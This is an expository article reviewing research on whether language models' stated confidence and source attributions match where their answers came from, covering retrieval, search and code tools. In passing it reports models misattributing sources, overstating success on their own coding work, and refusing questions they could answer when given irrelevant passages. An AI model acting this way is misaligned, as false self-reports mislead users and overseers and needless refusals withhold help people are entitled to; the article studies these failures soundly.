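# Whether a language model's stated confidence reflects where its knowledge came from

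## Source, stated source and stated confidence

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. When it answers a factual question, it can draw on information stored in its numerical weights during training and on text that a person or another program supplies during the conversation. The answer often looks the same either way, so a reader deciding how far to trust it has little to go on except how certain it sounds and what source the model gives for it.

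In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked one of their models, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" A model can arrive at the answer, "Idaho", in several ways, and the user sees the same word each time. Given only the question, the model may produce the answer from training, or it may guess. Given the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, which has the date in its opening sentence, it can copy the state from the text. With a search engine, it can send a query and answer from the pages it gets back.

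The *provenance* of an answer is where its content came from. The *source report* is what the model says when asked where the answer came from. A citation serves much the same purpose, but the model gives it without being asked. The *stated confidence* is how certain the model says it is. Nothing in the way a model generates text forces these three to agree. For example, a model can produce "Idaho" from training, attach a link to a page that a search happened to return, and add "I'm 95% sure".

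*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's report of its source as a claim about how it produced the answer, not about whether a document supports the answer. In the paper's example, a model sees either "The capital of France is Paris" or a sentence about the capital of Canada, and answers "Paris" to the same question in both cases. When asked for its source, the model names the document if it saw the sentence about France, and its own knowledge if it saw the one about Canada.

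### Where an answer can come from

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can recall from its trained weights without being given a document, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. *Context* is all the text in the model's input when it answers, such as the user's question and a pasted article.

In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program fetches passages and places them in the context before the model answers, as when a help-desk assistant pulls up pages of the manual for every query. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a model's parametric memory with a searchable memory that people could inspect and replace. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as two functions. The retriever takes a query and a collection of documents and returns a few passages. The model then takes the query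 and those passages and returns an answer with a confidence score, and an error can enter at either step.

A *tool call* is a request that the model writes for another program to carry out, such as the search query "rodeo hall of fame 2013" or a few lines of code. The result is then added to the context. More can go wrong with a tool call than with a pasted article. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an account of tests on news questions in February 2026, lists a false name in the question, a retrieved page that lacks the needed fact, and a model that fails to extract a fact the page contains.

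### How a model expresses certainty

The simplest way to elicit a model's confidence is to ask for a number, such as a probability from 0 to 100. Researchers also ask for a fixed phrase ("certain" or "uncertain"), or let the model write ordinary prose and look for hedges. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "probably" in "It's probably Idaho." Numbers are easier to score than hedges, because someone has to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for. However, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) cites work in which modern models matched people's average reading of such words reasonably well. The score can also change with how the question is asked.

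*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before it reasons, which estimates its chance of solving the problem, from the confidence it states after answering, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. The same distinction presumably applies to confidence stated before and after a search, since the results may make a hopeless question easy.

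*Token probability* is the likelihood that the model assigns internally to each token of its answer, as distinct from the confidence it states. For example, it might assign 0.4 to "Idaho" as the next word and 0.3 to "Texas", though a user normally doesn't see these numbers. Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to use particular words, which only partly reflects whether the answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although both are the same answer.

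Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, compared token probability with stated confidence on the same questions, using four models of the GPT-3.5 generation. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.38, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. Token probability better predicted which answers were correct, once the researchers had tuned a cut-off on similar questions. Yet *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models as content moderators, found that stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than token probability for every model it covered. The studies differ in their tasks and in how they evaluated confidence, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but neither measure can substitute for the other.

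Early work on whether models "know what they know" mostly did not study the confidence they state in words. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. For the rodeo question, the largest model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. This rose to 78% when the Wikipedia article was placed before the question, even though the model had been trained to make these predictions only on questions without added material. The predictions came from an extra output trained for this purpose, so they show what researchers could extract from the model but not what it would have told a user. They were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task. The evidence has remained mixed, and *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, cites studies on both sides.

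### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

The increase from 18% to 78% is in a sensible direction, since the article contains the answer. Whether it is the right size depends on how often the model is correct with and without such an article.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 80%, four in five are right. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten of them, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

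$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group and $n$ is the total number of answers. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.20. *NOVA* follows earlier work in treating an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory.

When applied to confidence, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. A model that puts 61% on every correct answer and 60% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even if it is badly calibrated. Real models often rank correct answers above wrong ones moderately well while overstating their certainty. In an example from Steyvers and Peters, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice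 questions but was still overconfident.

Finlay and colleagues warn that a model can look well calibrated on ECE by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence, even though that confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same criticism in statistical terms, noting that trivial predictors can minimise ECE. This weakness matters a good deal for questions about provenance.

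### Calibration within each source

An answer's source should change a model's stated confidence only as far as it affects the answer's reliability. An encyclopedia adds almost nothing to what a model learned in training about the capital of France, so the stated confidence should hardly change, but it adds a lot for the rodeo question. A passage on some other subject adds nothing, and a model should not become more certain merely because it was given text.

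The source of an answer often affects its accuracy. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of factual recall, tests models without tools, because with tools they score almost perfectly and the test no longer measures memory. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small models whose training data can be inspected. On the SQuAD question set, adding a passage that contained the answer to the prompt multiplied accuracy by 4.4 for the smallest model and by 2.6 for the largest. Accuracy rose sharply even when the passage came from the models' own training data, so having trained on a text is a poor substitute for having it in the prompt.

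This doesn't mean that answers from documents are always more accurate than answers from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for three models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory, 77.7% with search and 69.6% when answering from supplied documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, 83.8% and 69.0%, so its lowest score was with supplied documents. Because these were separate tests, the gaps between scores don't measure how a document affects an answer, but they also don't support assuming that having one raises accuracy by a fixed amount.

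In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers from memory, 60 of them correct, and 100 from documents, 90 of them correct. Overall, 150 of the 200 answers are correct, or 75%. We can compare a model that states 75% confidence every time with one that gives the same answers but states a different confidence for each source.

| Answers | Correct | Flat confidence | Gap | Confidence by source | Gap |
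|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from memory | 60% | 75% | 15 points too high | 60% | 0 |
| 100 from documents | 90% | 75% | 15 points too low | 90% | 0 |
| All 200 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% on average | 0 |

Both models have an overall ECE of exactly zero, and ECE separates them only when it is computed within each source. A user who acts on any answer with confidence above 70% would act on all 200 of the flat model's answers, 50 of which are wrong. With confidence by source, the same user would act on only the 100 document answers, 10 of which are wrong, and would know to check the rest. AUROC partly reflects this difference, rising from 0.5 to 0.7. Within each source it stays at 0.5, because a model that puts 60% on every answer from memory doesn't show which 40 are wrong. Calibration within each source is therefore a modest requirement, since a model can meet it without distinguishing right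 answers from wrong ones within a source.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that a confidence score can be calibrated on average but not within particular groups of questions. For example, a perfectly calibrated score can be too high for academic citations and too low for state capitals. They aim for multicalibration, a stronger property that requires calibration within every listed group, even where groups overlap (*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, 2026). Calibration within each source is the case where answers are grouped by where they came from.

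Averages hide gaps of this kind in real data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual model with an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese items overall and 0.312 on those about dates and times. In *Safety-Flag*, the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, which the model tended to flag wrongly. Neither comparison groups answers by source, so they show only that a good overall ECE does not rule out poor calibration on some subsets.

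### A true account of the source

A model's confidence should match its accuracy within each source, and the model should correctly report the source of each answer. It can do either without the other. If the model with confidence by source cited a document for all 200 answers, its confidence would still be right, but half its citations would be false. If the flat model correctly labeled each answer "from memory" or "from the document", its confidence would still be off by 15 points on every answer.

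Readers have reason to want both the stated source and the stated confidence to be accurate. If the stated source is correct, a reader who knows that source's track record can correct a bad confidence score. Accurate confidence scores don't let the reader correct a wrongly stated source, though, and the reader needs the correct source to find which answers relied on a document that turns out to be wrong.

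Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, propose that a model should name a piece of information if and only if its answer depends on it. To test for dependence, they take the model's answer with the information present, then collect four more with it removed. If the original answer matches the one the information points to, and at most one of the four does, the information counts as influential. If three or four still match, it doesn't. By this standard, a citation can be false even when the cited passage supports the answer, because the model may have answered from memory and then found a passage that agrees (post-rationalisation).

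In the Paris example, the model answers "Paris" whether or not the document mentions France. By the removal test, the document made no difference, so naming it as the source would be a false attribution. Afendulev and colleagues treat that same attribution as the expected one, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't separate having evidence available from using it. Both readings are defensible. When memory and document agree, there may be no single correct answer about where the model's response came from, so the clearest tests are those in which the two disagree.

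Current models do badly at reporting what their answers relied on when the removal test gives a clear result. Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end each response with a line naming whatever the answer relied on. Nine of the eleven named the suggestion in only 1 to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of such cases and GPT-5.5 in 55%, but they also named it in 65% and 23%, respectively, of the cases where it had made no difference.

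## Experiments that add documents to the prompt

To test how documents affect a model's stated confidence, researchers can put one or more passages in the prompt with a question whose answer they know, then record the model's answer and confidence. Then they change the passages and ask the same question again. Any consistent change in confidence must come from the passages. Because the researchers chose the passages, they also know whether anything in them justifies the change.

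### Unhelpful passages next to a correct one

In *NOVA*, from January 2026, Liu and colleagues ran this experiment on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, and two small reasoning models that DeepSeek built on the Llama and Qwen families. They began with ordinary RAG, fetching three passages per question from Wikipedia. Every model's ECE, averaged over four sets of questions, was above 0.4 with either of two search methods.

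To find the cause, they replaced the search results with passages of known quality. Every prompt contained a correct passage, meaning one that supported the right answer. In one setting, it was the only passage. In the other three, it came with two passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to be irrelevant (about another subject), relevant (about the right people or topic, but without the answer) or counterfactual (arguing for a particular wrong answer). The table gives results for two of the models, averaged over the four question sets and the correct passage's three possible positions.

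| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| With two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| With two relevant | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| With two counterfactual | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Liu and colleagues also plotted average confidence on two of the question sets. Adding irrelevant or relevant passages to the correct one raised confidence, although neither kind contained information about the answer. Adding counterfactual passages left confidence about the same as with the correct passage alone.

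The flat confidence under contradiction is the more damaging result. Llama's ECE rose by 0.4 in that setting, probably because accuracy fell by about 40 points while confidence hardly moved. AUROC was about 0.5, so stated confidence also didn't help identify the wrong answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's AUROC fell as low as 0.29, which means its wrong answers usually had higher stated confidence than its right ones.

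One of the paper's examples asks for the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. The correct passage names Rigel VII, while two counterfactual passages name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama identified the conflict, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage made the most direct statement, and gave a confidence of 80%. Since each passage named a different planet and there was no reason to prefer any of them, a confidence nearer a third would have been sensible.

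The harm from irrelevant passages is less uniform. Llama's ECE rose by 0.07, but the DeepSeek model's rose by only 0.013, well within the ±0.035 margin that Liu and colleagues give for a set of 800 questions. AUROC fell in both models. It's therefore safer to conclude that irrelevant passages made confidence less informative than to conclude that they always made the model much more overconfident.

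### Training a model to discount bad passages

Liu and colleagues then wrote three rules for how a model ought to respond. Let $f(q,P)$ be the answer and confidence that a model gives to question $q$ with passages $P$ in the prompt, and $f(q,\varnothing)$ what it gives with no passages. If some passages are irrelevant, removing them should make no difference:

$$f(q,P)\approx f(q,P\setminus P_{\mathrm{irr}})$$

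If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory, so $f(q,P)\approx f(q,\varnothing)$. The same should hold if the passages contradict each other, because the model can't reliably tell which is true.

The rule about contradiction is the most debatable. It treats conflicting documents as no more useful than no documents. This suits passages that another model invented, when nothing indicates which one is true. But if an official record and an anonymous comment disagree, the record usually deserves more trust, and a model's memory can't help with a question about last week's news.

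To teach the rules, Liu and colleagues gave each model training questions with passages that contradicted each other, agreed, or lacked the answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage separately, judged them together, applied the rules, and then gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers discarded responses whose judgments didn't match the known types of the passages. This removed a little over half of the correctly formatted responses from the two Llama-based models and about two-thirds from the two Qwen-based ones, so the models often misjudged the passages even when told to examine them one by one.

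For each question, the researchers kept whichever remaining response had the lowest *Brier score*, the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer scores 0.64 at 80% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. They then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses.

The next table compares the trained models with two simpler remedies. One puts the rules in the prompt without training. The other trains on the same answers and confidence scores but leaves out the reasoning about passages. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over the four question sets.

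| Model | No remedy | Rules in prompt | Trained without the reasoning | Trained with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411, 0.605 | 0.314, 0.667 | 0.353, 0.686 | 0.266, 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366, 0.730 | 0.323, 0.697 | 0.315, 0.722 | 0.264, 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407, 0.657 | 0.373, 0.615 | 0.440, 0.603 | 0.311, 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437, 0.654 | 0.388, 0.571 | 0.517, 0.573 | 0.344, 0.723 |

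Full training lowered ECE by 0.109 on average. Putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half that reduction, but AUROC fell in three of the four models. Those three probably became less confident in general without getting better at spotting their errors, and Finlay and colleagues warn that ECE can improve in this way. Training without the reasoning made both DeepSeek models worse than no remedy.

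The gains carried over to passages fetched by a real search method, where ECE fell by 0.19 on average with one of the two methods. But Llama, which improved the most in the controlled test, lost about 5% in accuracy, while the other three models gained 1 to 2 points. Every model in the table still has an unsatisfactory ECE, above 0.25.

On the *Simpsons* question, the trained Llama model identified the three-way conflict, wrote that it could not rely on the passages, and lowered its confidence to 10%. Liu and colleagues say the contradiction rule is meant to work this way, and that it may reduce confidence in an answer without correcting the answer.

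### When no passage helps

All four of NOVA's main settings include a correct passage, so they don't show how confidence changes when a model that had no documents is given only unhelpful ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They tested Llama-3.1-8B in English and Qwen-2.5-7B in Chinese on simple factual questions, with 0, 10 or 20 passages. Search methods had ranked their unhelpful passages as similar to the question, so these passages are closer to NOVA's relevant passages than to its irrelevant ones.

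They measured confidence in several ways. They asked for it using four different prompts. They also sampled 16 answers to the same question and counted how many agreed with the most common one. The table gives Brier scores for the simplest prompt and for agreement among the sampled answers. Lower is better, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.25.

| Model and measure | No passages | 10 unhelpful | 1 correct, 9 unhelpful | 5 correct, 5 unhelpful | 1 correct, 19 unhelpful |
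|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.242 | 0.124 |
| Qwen, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

With no passages, both models' stated confidence was worse than always stating 50%. This matters for NOVA because under two of its rules, the model falls back on its memory. If the model simply stated the confidence it would have stated from memory, it would be overconfident there too. NOVA's training avoids this only because it selects responses by how well their confidence matched the outcome.

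One correct passage among nine unhelpful ones improved agreement scores sharply for both models. Five correct passages improved Llama's calibration further but worsened Qwen's on both measures. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked for five guesses and, in a separate turn, for the model's confidence, Qwen's score rose from 0.165 with ten unhelpful passages to 0.412 when one of the ten was correct.

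Unhelpful passages also made the models refuse questions they could answer unaided. In an example from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, a model that can correctly give February 20 as the closing date of the 2022 Winter Olympics replies "I don't know" when given a passage about a bobsledding event on February 14. With no passages, Qwen refused none of the questions it had earlier shown it could answer. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 36% of them, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 41% to 17%. When one of the ten passages was correct, it refused no questions and got 86% right.

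A refusal is a strong expression of uncertainty, yet the model often refused questions whose answers it knew. Training it to refuse made this problem worse. After a standard method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its memory, Qwen refused 68% of the known questions when all the passages were unhelpful. Including unhelpful passages in the training examples reduced this to 27%. Refusing at the right times is evidently a separate skill from stating the right confidence, because two versions that were trained to always give the correct answer, and never refused, had slightly better overall Brier scores than the version that refused 27%.

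Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tried using the shift in uncertainty as a signal. They ran each question with and without passages and took the difference:

$$\Delta U = U_{\text{with passages}} - U_{\text{without passages}}$$

The method used this and the model's uncertainty without passages to infer whether the model could rely on its memory. It considered refusing only when neither the model's memory nor the passages seemed adequate. When all the passages were unhelpful, the untrained model with a single uncertainty cut-off refused 77% of the known questions. The two-step method reduced this to 28% and raised overall accuracy from 44% to 52%. It requires running the model twice and tuning the cut-offs on similar questions, but it shows that the way passages change a model's uncertainty can help identify what the model knows.

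### Inflated or diffuse?

The two studies seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues found that unhelpful passages inflate confidence, whereas Zhou, Huang and colleagues found that when all the passages are unhelpful, confidence spreads more widely across the scale and calibration gets worse. The studies differ in how they measured confidence and in whether a correct passage was present, and both differences affect the results.

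The choice of measure can reverse the result even when the passages stay the same. Giving Llama ten unhelpful passages instead of none worsened its Brier score on all three measures based on the consistency of its answers, but improved it on all four prompts that asked for its confidence. Zhou, Huang and colleagues based their conclusion about diffuse confidence on the consistency measures, because these performed best overall. The two kinds of measure could diverge if unhelpful passages suggest different wrong answers. The model's 16 samples would then agree less often, while it might still state 80% confidence each time.

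Part of the apparent improvement in stated confidence comes from the Brier score itself, though. If a model always states the same confidence $c$ and is right a fraction $p$ of the time, then

$$\text{Brier} = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the calibration gap. The second depends only on accuracy, and it shrinks when nearly every answer is wrong. Using this formula and Qwen's reported accuracy, we can roughly estimate its stated confidence. With no passages, a score of 0.477 at 41% accuracy corresponds to a confidence of about 90%. With ten unhelpful passages, 0.441 at 17% accuracy corresponds to about 72%. Qwen's confidence would then have fallen by 18 points while its accuracy fell by 24, so it would be slightly more overconfident than before even though its score improved. Llama's improvement, from 0.445 to 0.139, is too large to be explained by a drop in the second term alone.

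By this estimate, Qwen's stated confidence fell when it received only unhelpful passages. In NOVA, average confidence rose when unhelpful passages were added to a correct one. So the presence of a correct passage probably matters too. A model that finds the answer in one passage may treat the surrounding text as further support, while a model that doesn't find it in any passage has some reason to doubt itself. The estimate and the Brier scores in the table both leave out refusals. The models refused more often with unhelpful passages, so those scores cover a different set of answers in each setting. Neither study reports average stated confidence for the same answers with unhelpful text and with no text.

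### The same reasoning with unrelated text around it

An experiment on mathematics problems comes closer to that comparison. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) studied how unrelated text in the prompt, such as Shakespeare's plays or an earlier exchange on another problem, affects a model's reasoning. They mainly examined the length of the reasoning, and found that it was much shorter when the prompt contained such text. They also tested confidence while keeping the answer almost entirely fixed.

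They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for problems from MATH-500, a standard test set, and replaced the last 64 tokens with a sentence in which the model begins to rate its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then placed the same reasoning in prompts with different amounts of unrelated text and let the model complete the rating. The table shows how often it chose "Almost certain".

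| Prompt in which the model wrote the reasoning | Problem alone | 128 tokens of Shakespeare | 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| With Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After another problem | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

Each row contains the same reasoning, so the mathematics can't explain the differences. The model became more certain as the amount of Shakespeare increased, and even 128 tokens had some effect. When the model's reasoning mentioned the plays at all, it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant, so recognizing that text is irrelevant doesn't stop the text from affecting confidence.

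The model wrote shorter reasoning when Shakespeare was in the prompt, and did less checking after its first candidate answer. When rated with only the problem in the prompt, this reasoning received the top rating 41.2% of the time, compared with 62.0% for reasoning written without the plays. When rated with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, it received the top rating 85.4% of the time. Unrelated text can therefore make a model check its work less and also hide the loss of certainty that would otherwise follow.

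The size of the effect depends on the rating scale. Qwen3-32B nearly always chose one of the top two steps, "Highly likely" or "Almost certain", so the table mostly shows shifts between confidence in the 80s and in the 90s. When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99, the model nearly always gave 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose only from 85.9% to 90.4% for reasoning written without added text. The difference was statistically significant, but a user would hardly notice it. When the model rated only the first half of the reasoning, it chose the top rating less often overall, but adding 16,000 tokens of unrelated text still raised the share from 38.0% to 57.8%.

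Rodionov and colleagues did not check whether the higher ratings were less accurate, and a model that was underconfident to begin with could have become better calibrated. There is still some reason for concern, because on a harder set of olympiad problems the plays lowered the accuracy of all five models tested, including the proprietary Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The researchers ran the confidence test only on Qwen3-32B, so it is unclear whether larger models show the same effect.

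Removing evidence can affect confidence just as little. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that cutting the number of frames a model saw from 18 to 6 lowered its self-reported confidence by only 3.3%. But neighboring frames often show much the same thing, so losing two-thirds of them doesn't mean losing two-thirds of the information, and the error rate at a given level of confidence stayed about the same. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the Shakespeare test, where confidence should have barely changed.

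### Partial memory

Measuring how a document changes a model's confidence requires knowing its confidence without the document, which depends on how well the model recalls the fact. Zhou, Huang and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by how reliably the model answered them unaided. Without passages, the model was slightly underconfident in the group it answered most reliably and overconfident in the other three.

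*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, listed on the ICML 2026 website, reports that partial or out-of-date memory produces much stronger overconfidence than either complete ignorance or answering from supplied evidence. It also reports that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration depending on the source of that accuracy. So far, these claims rest on an abstract that names no models and gives no figures. The results from Zhou, Huang and colleagues are compatible with them, but they also found overconfidence on unknown facts and didn't show that it is worse on half-remembered ones.

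If the claim holds, treating "from memory" as a single source is too coarse. A model that learned who held an office but missed a later change would be more misleading than one that had never heard of the office. A current document would help most in the first case, where the model seems least to need one.

### Whether the model used the passage

In these experiments, a change in confidence does not reliably show whether a model relied on a document. In the Shakespeare test, confidence rose even though the added text could not help solve the problem. With NOVA's counterfactual passages, average confidence hardly moved, but the jump in calibration error suggests that the passages changed many answers.

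A model is expected to answer the rodeo question more confidently once it has the article. It may do so because it read the answer there, or because it remembered the answer and became more certain when the prompt contained text on the subject. Adding a passage changes the prompt's length, its topic and the available evidence all at once, so the higher confidence fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers have to edit the fact inside the passage and see whether the answer changes with it. The explanations are even harder to separate when the model does its own searching, because it also chooses which passages it sees.

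## Experiments that let the model search or run code

A model that runs its own searches decides what to look for and when to stop and answer. Its confidence may depend both on what it finds and on having searched at all. If so, searching could make the model more certain regardless of the results.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that, in their experiments, search made a model more confident in its wrong answers and running code made it less confident in them. The paper calls search engines *evidence tools* because they bring in outside information, and code interpreters *verification tools* because they run the model's program and report the outcome.

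### Confidence in wrong answers

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, without tools, with a prompt that let it call a tool, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Here the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format, not on the model's confidence.

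The search questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The code questions came from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and from MATH-500.

The measure is *mean confidence on incorrect predictions* (MCIP):

$$\mathrm{MCIP}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{i\in D_{\text{wrong}}}\hat p_i$$

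Here $\hat p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer to question $i$, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the set of questions it got wrong in all three settings. If there were two such questions and the model stated 90% and 80%, its MCIP would be 0.85. Each cell below gives accuracy on all questions, then MCIP.

| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
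| HotpotQA, search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

For each tool, the difference is in the same direction on every question set. Xuan and colleagues report that the differences between no tool and trained tool use are statistically significant.

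Keeping only the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings makes the comparison fair, since each setting is judged on the same questions. But it also leaves out every question that a tool helped the model get right, and it excludes at least 43% of Natural Questions. The model had no good reason to become more confident on the remaining questions, but MCIP doesn't show whether its calibration improved or worsened overall.

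Calibration may well have improved on Natural Questions. Without tools, the model was right 15.5% of the time. If it was about as confident in its correct answers as in the wrong ones that MCIP covers, its average confidence was about 88%, or 72 points above its accuracy. The search-trained model had an ECE of 0.528, so search would have narrowed the gap to 53 points, even as the model became more certain of its mistakes. On HotpotQA, the same estimate gives a gap of 67 points without tools, compared with an ECE of 0.699 after training, so calibration there was about the same or slightly worse.

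On the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, prompting the model to use code cut its accuracy by 8 points and its MCIP by only 5. The drop in MCIP isn't evidence of better judgment, because a model that struggles to write a working program has good reason to be less certain. Trained tool use provides stronger evidence, since accuracy rose while confidence in wrong answers fell. However, the model's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 87% on an exam where it got more than four in five problems wrong.

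### Do error messages explain the difference?

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A program with a misspelled variable stops with an error, which gives the model evidence of the mistake, but a search engine nearly always returns results, even when none of them answer the question. They suggest that the model treats having searched as sufficient checking, and mistakes words shared by the question and a page for support.

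This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require comparing runs in which the code failed with runs in which it worked, or giving the model empty search results. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics. Without tools, the model was already more confident in its wrong answers in mathematics than in its wrong answers to factual questions, so its confidence had less room to rise in mathematics.

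The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of searching from the effect of the text that a search adds. The search-trained model used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so falsehoods on the open web can't explain its confidence, but unhelpful passages could have raised it, as they did in *NOVA*.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) offers another explanation for overconfidence in *agents*, models that carry out a task in several steps with tools. An agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticize it. The paper also cites a survey that found that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's context grows. But running code also commits an agent to an approach and lengthens its context, so by this account confidence should rise in mathematics too, whereas the small Qwen model became less confident when it ran code.

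Larger models also become less confident while working with code, but not in a useful way. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult software tasks to GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They showed the unfinished work to another instance of the same model and asked it to estimate the chance of success. The average estimate fell between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude.

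However, the estimates fell about as much on tasks that ended in success as on those that ended in failure, so lower confidence during coding doesn't establish that a model has noticed its errors. When the models reviewed finished work, their estimates were high again, averaging 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The reviewing models could read files but not run code, so the study doesn't show how error messages would have changed their estimates.

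There is also evidence that a search agent forms much of its confidence before it writes the answer. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, asked agents for their confidence after each search and again after the answer. In all four models they compared, confidence stated after the last search had a lower ECE than confidence stated after the answer. In one of those models, they also took runs that ended in wrong answers and replaced the internal activity at a single token with the average from runs that ended in right answers. This raised the first digit of the model's final confidence by as much as 0.36 on average when done where the model stated its confidence after the last search, but shifted it by at most 0.07 when done at the end of the answer.

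This fits the idea that searching sets the confidence and the answer changes it little. But an agent that has just stated 90% confidence may repeat that number, and its last search also determined what it had read. The 2025 benchmark *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* suggests a more direct test, because it measures how often an agent chooses to answer at each level of evidence quality. If searching itself makes an agent confident, the agent should answer often even when its searches have found nothing useful.

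*Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) reports that web search made a fact-checking system express more uncertainty and improved its calibration. Search therefore doesn't always inflate confidence, although this system is older and its task is different.

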